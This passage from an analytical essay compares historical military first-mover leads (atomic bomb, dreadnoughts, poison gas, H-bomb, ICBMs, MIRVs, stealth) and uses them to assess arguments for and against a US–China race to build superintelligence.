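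### What a longer monopoly would have required

Better security was the most obvious way to keep the lead longer. If Groves had caught every spy, the Soviet test might have come in late 1950 or 1951. If American troops had also reached all the German uranium first, it might have come in 1952. Suppressing the Smyth Report would have added a little more time, but it would have left Americans ignorant of what their government had built. Secrecy could not hide that a bomb worked once the United States had dropped two. A much longer delay would have required keeping the Red Army out of the Czech mines and stopping the Soviets from prospecting in their own country, which meant a war or an agreement on international control.

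A few more years of monopoly would have made little difference to American policy before 1949, because most officials already expected it to last until 1953 or later.

Without the Soviet test, the American crash programme for a hydrogen bomb and the call for rearmament would probably have come later. Gordin argues that the test gave people who already wanted a tougher policy a strong new argument. Edward Teller, a physicist, and Lewis Strauss, of the Atomic Energy Commission, had been pressing for a hydrogen bomb, a weapon with no theoretical limit on its power, while most of the scientists consulted opposed a crash programme. Truman approved one in January 1950, five months after the test. NSC-68, which called for rearmament, followed in April. The war in Korea might have produced the same result without the test, if Stalin had still allowed the war.

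A longer monopoly would also have tested American restraint much harder. If the Soviets had still had no bomb when Chinese troops attacked American forces in Korea in autumn 1950, Truman would have had to decide whether to use his much larger arsenal without fear of atomic retaliation.

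## First movers with other dangerous weapons

The atomic monopoly was short, and it gained the United States less than American leaders had hoped. But it is a single case, and Stalin was an unusual opponent. Other governments have also been first with a dangerous weapon. We can compare their experiences more easily by asking in each case who moved first, how long the lead lasted, what it gained, and what the first mover later thought of it.

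### Battleships and poison gas

Britain completed the battleship HMS *Dreadnought* in December 1906, little more than a year after starting work. She carried ten heavy guns, instead of the few heavy guns and many lighter ones on older battleships, and her steam turbines made her faster than any battleship afloat. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) describes the ship as a new arrangement of existing technologies, and adds that Japan and the United States had the idea first but built more slowly.

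Germany's first ship of the type entered service in October 1909, so the lead lasted just under three years. *Dreadnought* had meanwhile made Britain's own older battleships obsolete, and Britain had far more of them than anyone else. Some British admirals complained at the time that the navy was giving up its advantage. Admiral John Fisher, who had championed the ship, thought other navies were about to build one anyway, and he was probably right. Britain still had about three modern battleships for every two German ones when war began in 1914, but it owed that margin to its shipyards and budget and little of it to the head start.

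Germany's lead in poison gas was even shorter. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened nearly 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it into the French lines. The defenders fled or suffocated, leaving a gap about four miles wide. The German command regarded the attack as an experiment and had no reserves ready to push through. Allied soldiers were wearing improvised masks within days, and the British released chlorine at Loos in September.

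Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded a German army nearby, had predicted this, warning that the enemy would copy the weapon and use it more often because the wind on the Western Front usually blew towards the Germans. Fritz Haber, the chemist who organised the attack, maintained however that a much larger first attack would have won the war. Nobody can test his claim, but a surprise of that kind works only once, and Germany used it on only four miles of the front, in Belgium.

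### The hydrogen bomb

In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether the United States should rush to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". The bomb uses a fission explosion to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fuse and release far more energy. Adding deuterium, which is cheap, makes the explosion bigger. The commissioners' memorandum, printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, described a weapon that would obliterate 100 square miles or more.

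Oppenheimer chaired the General Advisory Committee, and all eight members who attended opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. They did so even though they gave a concerted programme a better than even chance of success within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally because it "might become a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted Truman to condemn it and invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it.

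The advisers had considered that the Soviet Union might build a hydrogen bomb. They argued that building an American one would not deter it from doing so, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with. Fermi and Rabi's pledge also did not need inspectors, a requirement that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan. The committee believed that nobody could be confident in a design without exploding it, and the United States had just shown it could detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of miles away.

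Supporters of the hydrogen bomb, led by Edward Teller, replied that the Soviet Union would eventually build one, and that without it the United States would be a second-class power at best. Truman sided with them in January 1950.

The first American hydrogen bomb test, in November 1952, released energy equal to ten million tons of TNT, but the device was far too bulky to drop from an aircraft. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion, but it was probably less powerful than the largest American fission bomb. The United States exploded a hydrogen bomb suitable for aircraft in March 1954, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in November 1955. The American lead was therefore three years if measured from the 1952 test, or twenty months if measured from the first usable design.

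Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, later worked out in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* what might have happened if Truman had followed his advisers and held off on the hydrogen bomb while the Soviet Union went ahead. York assumes that the Soviet test of August 1953 would have shocked Washington into a crash programme. If that programme had moved as fast as the real one, the United States would have had a hydrogen bomb by about April 1956. In his worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would still have tested its own in November 1955, five months earlier. He thinks this gap would hardly have mattered, because a country needs years to turn a prototype into an arsenal, and the United States already had a large stock of atomic bombs.

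York considers it more likely that the Soviet test would have been delayed until 1957 or 1958. Soviet scientists learned from the American test of 1952 that a much better design existed, and fallout from the test may have given them clues about how the design worked. It is doubtful that the fallout helped. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, recalled that he and a colleague collected fresh snow to look for traces of the test, but a chemist poured the concentrated sample down the drain.

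York argues persuasively about the military balance but discusses politics less. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Americans panicked even though their own forces were much stronger, and a Soviet lead in hydrogen bombs might have had a similar effect. York also thinks restraint had much less than an even chance of leading to an agreement. By his account, both countries had begun high-priority programmes at about the same time, so the Soviet programme did not depend on Truman's decision. The United States could have risked restraint mainly because it was so far ahead in ordinary atomic bombs.

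### The missile gap

The Soviet Union was first with the intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, which can carry a warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour. The Soviets tested one in August 1957 and used the same type of rocket to launch the satellite Sputnik that October. The first fully successful American test came in November 1958, fifteen months after the Soviet one.

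In November 1957 the Gaither committee, a panel advising Eisenhower, warned that the United States was falling dangerously behind the Soviet Union. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred missiles by about 1960. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages".

He was bluffing. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, recalled a secret 1961 estimate that the Soviets had four ICBMs, against about forty American ones. In *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs*, edited by Krepon, Wheeler and Mason (2016), the Russian analysts Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin put the whole first generation of Soviet ICBMs at twenty to thirty, all vulnerable and needing several hours to prepare for launch. Either number was much too small for a disarming attack on the United States.

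Khrushchev therefore gained fifteen months of prestige but no lasting concession from a weapon he had barely built. The American buildup in response continued for years after his lead ended. Arbatov and Dvorkin count twelve American ICBMs and two missile submarines when President John Kennedy took office in January 1961. By late 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines, a fortyfold increase in launchers.

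The bluff helped to start the build-up, but officials continued it after they knew the alarm was false. Most of the missiles entered service after Washington had learned that it was ahead, and Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, did not settle on a limit of 1,000 for the main type of ICBM until 1964. One of the officials' reasons was that they wanted to be able to destroy Soviet nuclear forces before those forces could be used, which required more missiles each time the Soviet Union added some.

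### Multiple warheads

In the mid-1960s the Pentagon decided to put several warheads on each missile and aim each at a different target. These multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, were meant to overwhelm the missile defences that Americans expected the Soviet Union to build. Arbatov and Dvorkin call the fear of these defences "completely overblown", since the Soviet Union deployed only a limited system around Moscow.

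MIRVs also made striking first more attractive. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys 500 silos and has nothing left, while the victim still has 500 missiles. With three warheads per missile, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. The example leaves out submarines, which made a real attack of this kind hopeless, but planners on both sides still worried about their silos.

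The first American MIRVs became operational in June 1970. The Soviet Union had not yet tested any, so there was a brief chance to ban them. Gerard Smith, the chief American arms negotiator, told Nixon and his advisers in 1969 that leaving a weapon out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, offered a ban only on conditions they knew Moscow would refuse. According to Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), these included inspecting Soviet air-defence missiles on site and dismantling early-warning radars. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, remembered Kissinger teasing him for proposing to ban something only the Americans had.

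The 1972 agreements limited missile defences so tightly that MIRVs lost their original purpose, but they did not limit MIRVs. Kissinger told senators that June that the American lead in warheads would last even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs too. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) finds that Kissinger and Nixon badly misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would catch up. In 1969 Smith's agency had expected the largest Soviet missiles to carry eight warheads by 1978, but missiles with eight warheads entered service in 1975. Kieninger dates the first Soviet MIRV deployment to 1974. At sea the Americans stayed ahead for six or seven years.

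Once the Soviet Union caught up, MIRVs became a threat to the United States, which had invented them. Soviet ICBMs were larger than American ones and could carry more warheads. According to calculations in an official U.S. Defense Department history, a couple of hundred of them could have destroyed the most accurate American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Five years later he said that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs.

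In the volume edited by Krepon and colleagues, Brendan Green and Austin Long defend the American decision. They argue that American leaders wanted accurate multiple warheads (MIRVs) because allies and opponents paid attention to the nuclear balance, even when neither side could win a nuclear war. The Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year at the time, and MIRVs were the cheapest way to keep up. Arbatov and Dvorkin reply that an early ban would have made the rivalry much less intense. But their own history gives some reason to doubt this, since the Soviet system they describe seldom turned a weapon down. Two design bureaus, each with powerful patrons, competed to build a new missile with MIRVs, and the leadership bought both designs.

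The Soviet Union was therefore likely to build MIRVs once the technology was within reach, unless an agreement prevented it. Each side could monitor the other's missile tests from a distance, and neither would have relied on MIRVs it had never tested. In 1969, a ban on MIRV tests would have been easier to verify than almost any other limit on nuclear weapons, but by 1975 it was too late for one.

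### Giving up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, whatever other countries did. Truman had refused to renounce the hydrogen bomb in this way. The American biological weapons programme had been running since 1943 and was probably the most advanced in the world. Nixon's advisers thought that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack, and that further American work would mostly help poorer countries learn to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

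The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes disguised as civilian laboratories. Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating as well. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when scientists began defecting in 1989.

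This counts against the hope, held by the majority of the 1949 advisers, that a rival will copy one's restraint. It gives more support to their other argument. The Soviet Union had this field largely to itself for about twenty years and is not known to have gained anything from it, partly because a government cannot threaten anyone with a weapon it denies having. Nobody knows what the weapons would have done in a war. The treaty had no inspections, and a laboratory is much easier to hide than a nuclear test.

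### How the leads compare

The table adds stealth aircraft, which are designed to be hard to see on radar.

| Weapon | First mover | Lead over main rival | What the lead gained | Later view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship | Britain, 1906 | Under 3 years | Little; Britain's older fleet lost its value | Divided; Fisher never regretted it |
| Poison gas | Germany, 1915 | 5 months | A four-mile gap in the line | Haber blamed timid use |
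| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | 3 years, or 20 months for usable designs | No known concession | York thought waiting would have been safe |
| ICBM | Soviet Union, 1957 | 15 months in testing, none in numbers | Prestige | The bluff helped start an American build-up |
| MIRVs | United States, 1970 | 4 to 5 years on land, 6 to 7 at sea | Thousands of extra warheads | Kissinger regretted it |
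| Biological weapons | United States, which gave them up in 1969 | Not applicable | Not applicable | No return to the programme |
| Stealth aircraft | United States, 1983 | About 34 years | Attacks on well-defended targets in Iraq | No regret |

The four-year atomic monopoly was fairly long by this standard. Only the lead in stealth lasted much longer. None of the shorter leads produced a lasting political concession from the main rival, and in several cases the rival's response left the first mover facing a worse threat than before.

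But these cases are famous largely because rivals caught up, while leads that nobody challenged seldom get as much attention. Most of the cases also involve two great powers with similar industries. Being ahead has often been decisive against weaker opponents. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian force with machine guns and modern artillery killed about 10,000 men and lost about fifty. A list of arms races leaves out such battles, so it makes military leads look shorter and less useful than they have been.

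### Why some leads last

Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that to adopt a new weapon, a country needs enough money to buy or build it, and armed forces able to change their recruitment, training and operations to suit it. In his account, the more money or change a weapon requires, the fewer countries adopt it and the longer the first mover stays ahead. According to *Book Review*, Horowitz estimates a military's ability to change from how much it spends on experiments and how long it has been since the country lost a major war or changed its regime, because old organisations tend to be rigid.

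Gas fits the theory very well. It was cheap, any army could use it, and it spread in months. A dreadnought was expensive but did not require a new kind of navy, so any government with the money could buy one. Brazil could not build one, but it ordered one from a British yard and received it in January 1910, three months after Germany got its first. Hydrogen bombs and MIRVs are expensive, and few countries have either. The Soviet Union acquired both quickly because it already had the laboratories, factories and missile forces they required. The theory is therefore better at predicting how many countries will adopt a weapon than how soon the strongest rival will.

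The theory's statistical support is also disputed. Horowitz applied it to suicide terrorism as well as to conventional armed forces, but critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF found that the results no longer supported it after they corrected problems in his research design. They still agree that organisation affects how most military innovations spread.

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), Andrea and Mauro Gilli put more weight on how hard a weapon is to make. They compare Germany's success in matching *Dreadnought* with China's difficulty in matching American stealth fighters, and argue that weapons have become so complex that copying no longer saves much time or money. The principles of stealth were never much of a secret. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) notes that a Soviet physicist published the basic theory in 1962, that Russia and China studied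 the wreck of an American stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia, and that China then spied on American programmes on a large scale.

The hard part of building stealth aircraft was getting thousands of components to work together. The Gillis write in The Washington Post that engineers on the F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft, estimated that the last 10 per cent of the work accounted for 40 per cent of the cost. China also struggled for years to make reliable engines, in which tiny manufacturing errors can ruin performance. The Gillis still considered the United States unrivalled in stealth in 2019, although China's J-20 stealth fighter had entered service two years earlier. China has since built the J-20 in large numbers and given it Chinese engines. The United States no longer has a monopoly on stealth fighters, and it is hard to judge from outside how much superiority it retains.

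Hydrogen bombs and MIRVs count against the Gillis' argument that complex weapons are hard to copy, since both were among the most complex weapons of their time and the Soviet Union matched them within a few years. The Gillis could answer that complexity has grown enormously since then. Complexity also varies among modern weapons, and The Diplomat points out that China has mastered precision-guided munitions, which mostly combine existing parts, better than stealth. The Soviet Union also treated nuclear parity as a matter of survival and gave the work almost unlimited resources, which few governments would do for a better fighter jet.

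A lead may also last because the rival does not know about it. From about 1960 American submarines were much quieter than Soviet ones and could often follow them without being heard. The Soviet navy does not seem to have realised how badly it was doing, so it had little reason to spend heavily on quieter submarines. John Walker, an American naval officer who began selling secrets in the late 1960s, helped to reveal the problem, and Soviet submarines became much quieter over the next fifteen years or so.

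## How the atomic precedent is argued over in AI policy

People who argue about artificial intelligence often cite the atomic bomb and rarely mention battleships or submarines. They usually focus more on the project that built the bomb than on the four years of monopoly that followed. Most of them have in mind AI that does not exist yet, either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans, or superintelligence, which would be far better than humans at nearly all of it. Some want the United States to get there before China, while others think that trying to would be disastrous. Both sides draw on the history of the 1940s and get some of it wrong.

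### Who invokes the Manhattan Project

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on AI and national security. In the chapter "IV. The Project", he predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028, much as it had taken charge of the bomb. He recalled that the atomic project began slowly, with Fermi waiting months for $6,000, but that the government moved fast once most scientists were convinced.

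Aschenbrenner called this mainly a forecast, but he also considered a government project the only sane option. He thought private companies could not keep out Chinese spies, and he did not want a chief executive in command of what would amount to a weapon of mass destruction. He believed a lead of months might decide a war, and he wanted the United States to have the "clear lead and breathing room" to deal with the dangers. Churchill had used almost the same phrase about the atomic monopoly in 1946.

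His account of the slow American start is accurate. But the scientists feared a German bomb, and Germany never seriously tried to build one.

Official bodies soon took up the comparison. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) records that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. That November, President Donald Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to use AI in scientific research. According to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), the order described the task as comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. Officials have therefore used the comparison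 for quite different things, since the commission wanted a programme to build AGI, while the Genesis Mission mostly applies AI to science.

People also use talk of a race to support very different policies on computer chips. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* notes that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, cited the need "to win the AI race" when he defended exports of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wants to protect the American lead by tightly controlling which chips China can buy.

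Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his employees and compares himself to Szilard, according to Dnes.bg's *Късметът може да изчезне*, a Bulgarian summary of a Foreign Affairs analysis. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes an October 2024 essay in which he called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and for an "eternal 1991". That year suits his purpose better than 1945 would, because the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. But the United States no longer had a nuclear monopoly by then, and it owed its position largely to its economy and its allies.

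In *The AI danger that matters most*, the newspaper columnist Marc Thiessen (2026) argues that falling behind China in AI would be far worse than falling behind the Soviet Union in missiles, because the United States could have caught up by building missiles faster. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who says that a lost lead in AI may be "never recoverable" because each generation of AI helps to build the next. Thiessen is right about missiles, as the brief Soviet lead of 1957 showed, but that history cannot support his conclusion about AI, which depends entirely on a forecast that AI will improve itself faster than rivals who are behind can copy it.

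### The steps from 1945 to the present

Nobody on this side sets out every step between the atomic bomb and a race for AGI. The argument seems to need five premises:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence soon, and if the United States is not first, China will be.
2. Whoever is first will have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all its rivals together.
3. The United States and its allies would use that advantage better than China would.
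4. A clear lead would also give them time to make the technology safe and to set rules for everyone else.
5. A large national effort can produce such a lead, as the Manhattan Project did.

The Manhattan Project is good evidence that a large national effort can work, although the Soviet Union then did the same with a much poorer economy.

The record also gives some support to the belief that it matters who is first. Truman was probably a much safer owner of the only atomic bombs than Stalin would have been, although American restraint in the 1940s was partly due to a shortage of bombs. This comparison rests on what their two governments had done, so it does not carry over to Washington and Beijing today. The same claim about AI would require comparing the present governments.

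The atomic monopoly is poor evidence that being first with advanced AI would give a country a decisive advantage. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes the security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch as saying that whoever has the best models and infrastructure will probably "win not just the AI race itself but the 21st century". In the late 1940s the United States had the only atomic bombs, but they did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe or blockading Berlin. Superintelligence might be much more useful than the small arsenal of those years. But someone who expects it to be decisive is predicting that it will differ from the early bomb, and so cannot use the bomb as proof.

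Aschenbrenner's hope that a lead would improve safety is harder to judge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to do more work on controlling AI, then use its strong position to oversee an international safety regime. The closest parallel in the 1940s was Stimson's plan for a halt in bomb-making, which Truman's government never put to Stalin. The one government with a chance to trade part of its lead for safety chose not to, which does not prove that such a trade is impossible.

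### Critics of the race

When the commission called for its new Manhattan Project, the physicist Max Tegmark replied that "an AGI race is a suicide race". A month later, Katzke and Futerman argued more carefully for a similar conclusion. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that governments know this.

They argue that one country could gain a decisive military advantage only if AI improved too suddenly for other countries to keep up and also gave its owner a defence against nuclear retaliation. A rival with nuclear weapons would therefore see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project was finished. Such rapid progress would also leave little time to learn how to control the system. And a system that could defeat every foreign army would give the few people in charge of it enormous power at home.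 The United States would have to avoid all three dangers to win.

The atomic bomb did not immediately transform the balance of power, since American planners still expected the Red Army to overrun Western Europe. People who want an AI race and people who fear one both assume that it did. Katzke and Futerman write that the argument for racing requires superintelligence to be like nuclear weapons in causing "an immediate and dramatic shift in the balance of power". The history does not refute their argument, which concerns what superintelligence would have to be like, but it supports the argument less than they suggest.

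Their argument is stronger when they cite Soviet spying. They say that if China can steal the results of an American project, the lead will disappear, and if it can't, China has more reason to attack. In the 1940s the Soviet Union, which was behind, stole a great deal and did not attack. But it had no means of striking American factories, whereas China has missiles that can reach them, so Soviet restraint is weak evidence that China would hold back.

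Katzke and Futerman see the race as a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, so they think governments could still avoid it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. The negotiations of 1946 look more like a prisoner's dilemma, at least on the Soviet side, since Stalin probably wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans did. But he had no reason to fear that a Soviet bomb would escape his control. Whether AI is different depends on how seriously both governments take the risk of losing control of it.

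The atomic monopoly offers only some reassurance that a monopoly on superintelligence would not be used to seize power at home. Congress put the bomb under a civilian commission, and Truman left office when his term ended. But an atomic bomb is almost useless against a president's domestic opponents, while a superintelligent system could watch, persuade or outmanoeuvre them. Aschenbrenner wanted a government project partly so that no company head could seize power. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator inside the government.

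Writing in October 2026, they name three risks of a race: that the United States loses it, that it leads to war, and that humans lose control of the result. They also question the steps Aschenbrenner's plan requires after the United States gets ahead. China must not attack while it still can. It must then either accept American terms or lose a war with losses Americans will accept, and Washington must care enough about safety to use its position to pursue it. The advocates of an ultimatum to Stalin relied on much the same sequence, which Truman's advisers did not find convincing.

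Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States share its research on AI safety, as it shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country wants its rivals to lose control of such dangerous technology. But the precedent may apply only narrowly. Hatz cites Jeffrey Ding's finding that sharing more complex nuclear safety technologies required close cooperation and a high degree of trust, because each side risked revealing secrets. Some methods of making AI obey instructions also make it more useful, so governments may hesitate to share them.

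### Whether China is racing

The case for hurrying assumes that China is trying to reach AGI first. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* disputes this, saying the Chinese government aims to put AI to work in factories, hospitals, laboratories, schools and public services. McDonald and Burrows, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, think such deployment matters far more than having the most powerful model. If they are right, a country could reach AGI first and still benefit less from AI than its rival.

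The AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further, saying in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the strict control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They add that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were in a race, since it has allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

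Some of the people promoting the idea have also stood to gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, addressed to Trump the day after his inauguration in January 2025. It read "America Must Win the AI War". A commercial motive does not make a claim false. The Air Force had an interest in predicting that the Soviets would soon have a bomb, and it turned out to be right.

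None of this shows that China's AI development has stalled. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Kyle Chan says the idea of a race "flattens everything". David Edelman agrees that the idea is too simple, but he thinks China does have a political and economic drive that revolves around a race. He thinks Americans use the word "race" more to justify policies they have already chosen. Brookings puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the American ones. Anthropic attributes their closeness to talent, gaps in the export controls, and distillation (training one model on the answers of another). With a gap of only months, China could start racing quickly if its leaders decided to.

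Rendall and colleagues also say only that China does not appear to be racing "at any rate in public". Outsiders can test Chinese models, so they know far more about what China can do than the Allies knew about Germany in 1942, but they know much less about what its leaders intend.

Stalin's behaviour suggests what might change those intentions. His spies had reported on the American bomb, but he ordered a crash programme only after it destroyed Hiroshima. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could similarly push China into one. But judging by Stalin's response, Beijing is more likely to react to a spectacular demonstration of what American AI can do than to another official comparing it to the Manhattan Project.

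### Objections to the comparison itself

Other critics think the bomb is the wrong example for either side. Gibbons argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, although she finds one useful: an American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the heads of AI companies can decide alone to release systems that might eventually harm millions of people. But the harm from AI would often come later, from strangers who misuse a system after its release. Gibbons wants the United States to give itself more time to prepare for these threats.

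In *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, a Financial Times column in Arabic translation, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects that comparing AI to the Manhattan Project makes the present look more respectable than it is. The Manhattan Project was a model of government planning, whereas AI grew out of search engines and advertising and now depends increasingly on Wall Street. The businessmen in charge have large conflicts of interest, so when they warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation, others suspect them of trying to protect their market position.

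Tooze also points out that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation, and that the danger to humanity came only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. He is right about the early arsenal, and this affects what can be learned from the monopoly. The world could have survived mistakes by officials in 1945 that might be fatal with a more destructive technology. Those officials also had several years to think before the danger reached that scale.

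The Foreign Affairs analysis that Dnes.bg summarises makes a more practical objection. Inspectors can track and account for uranium, but people can copy, move and adapt an AI model. AI also has not had an event like Hiroshima that makes the danger impossible to deny. These differences count against rules modelled on nuclear inspections, but they also weaken the case for being first. The United States could at least try to buy up the world's uranium, which is impossible with software. Chips are the nearest substitute, which is why Anthropic's case for an American lead depends so heavily on them.

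### What researchers use the comparison for

The academic literature uses the nuclear record for rather different purposes. Hatz reviewed 43 studies and sorted them into four groups: the early development of nuclear technology and attempts to control it, international strategy, international institutions and treaties, and safety rules within a country. The studies generally agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has many uses besides weapons.

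Hatz accepts that AI and nuclear technology are very different but still finds the comparison useful. Researchers can draw on it for concepts, such as deterrence, that describe rivalry between great powers, and for lessons from policies that failed. It also makes bold ideas easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed international control of the bomb. Unlike the argument for racing, none of these uses depends on showing that the American lead was beneficial.

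Her favourable view of the analogy may partly reflect how she chose the studies. She left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case closely enough, and works that made no recommendations about AI. Scholars who thought it worthless probably had little reason to write the kind of study she included.

One lesson in her review bears on Aschenbrenner's plan. Ord concludes from the Soviet spying that AI developers should not put off safety work until they are close to building a powerful system. Even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, he argues, the main ideas would leak and rival teams would be close behind, leaving little time for that work. The Soviet case supports him on leaks but less clearly on time, because even with stolen designs the Soviet Union had to build reactors and factories. Someone who stole a finished AI model could use it as soon as they had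 enough chips to run it.

### Combined positions in 2026

The two camps overlap. Within about two months of his advertisement, Wang had co-written a paper with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the researcher Dan Hendrycks. They warned, according to Common Dreams, that any country openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke sabotage by its rivals. The advertisement and the paper are compatible if Wang wanted the United States to lead without trying to shut everyone else out.

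The historian Niall Ferguson also takes the race as given. *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (Ferguson, June 2026) describes two races, one among American companies and the other between the United States and China, and calls for the kind of doctrine and arms control that steadied the Cold War. He is looking back to a time when both sides had the bomb. Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty limiting the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. If so, a country that insists on dominance may be delaying the agreements Ferguson wants. But that treaty mainly limited other countries, so it shows only that equals can cooperate against newcomers. Limits on the superpowers' own arsenals were harder to negotiate, as the failure to ban MIRVs showed.

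Amodei's change of emphasis attracted the most attention. On 12 September 2026 he published an essay urging his own industry to slow down and promised to give independent auditors permanent access to Anthropic's systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within an hour. Trump replied the next day that "whoever wins AI wins", and Vice President JD Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse.

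Amodei still argued for being ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What*, notes that the same essay describes a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the United States and the world. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how large a lead would have to be, how long it would have to last, and how slightly better models would lead to military domination. These are good questions, and they could also have been asked about the atomic monopoly in 1948. Bauschard also sees a contradiction in warning that AI may escape human control while wanting more of it than China has. The two positions can be consistent, because a country that is ahead can slow down a little without falling behind. Stimson's proposal of 1945 relied on the same reasoning.

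The research organisation RAND has tried to avoid choosing between advantage and restraint. Its "Freedom of Action" strategy, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, seeks both American advantage and humanity's survival. Because nobody knows how AI will develop, RAND wants the government to keep its options open by funding work now, including AI safety research and technology for verifying international agreements. Truman's government had made no comparable preparations by 1946 and had to work out a system of atomic control just before the negotiations began.

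On 25 September 2026, after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. The Express Tribune noted that China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The plainer name fits the view that Beijing thinks less about superintelligence than Washington does, though diplomats have many reasons for choosing a name. American and Soviet officials also began talking about the bomb within months of Hiroshima, but they never agreed on how to control it.

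## How a lead in AI compares with the atomic monopoly

The United States had the only atomic bombs for 49 months. Most estimates put its lead over China in AI at well under a year, and China already has capable models. With nuclear weapons, a lead like this would be called superiority rather than a monopoly. A country could still gain a monopoly in AI if it reached superintelligence first and no lesser system could compete. People who want the United States to hurry mostly have this possibility in mind.

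### Measuring the lead

Researchers estimate the lead by testing models and working out how long ago the leaders performed as well as the followers do now. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs tests in several fields. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure for hacking.

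Some of these estimates compare countries. Others compare closed models, which people can use only through the company that made them, with open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the two kinds of comparison overlap.

| Source | Comparison | Lag | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
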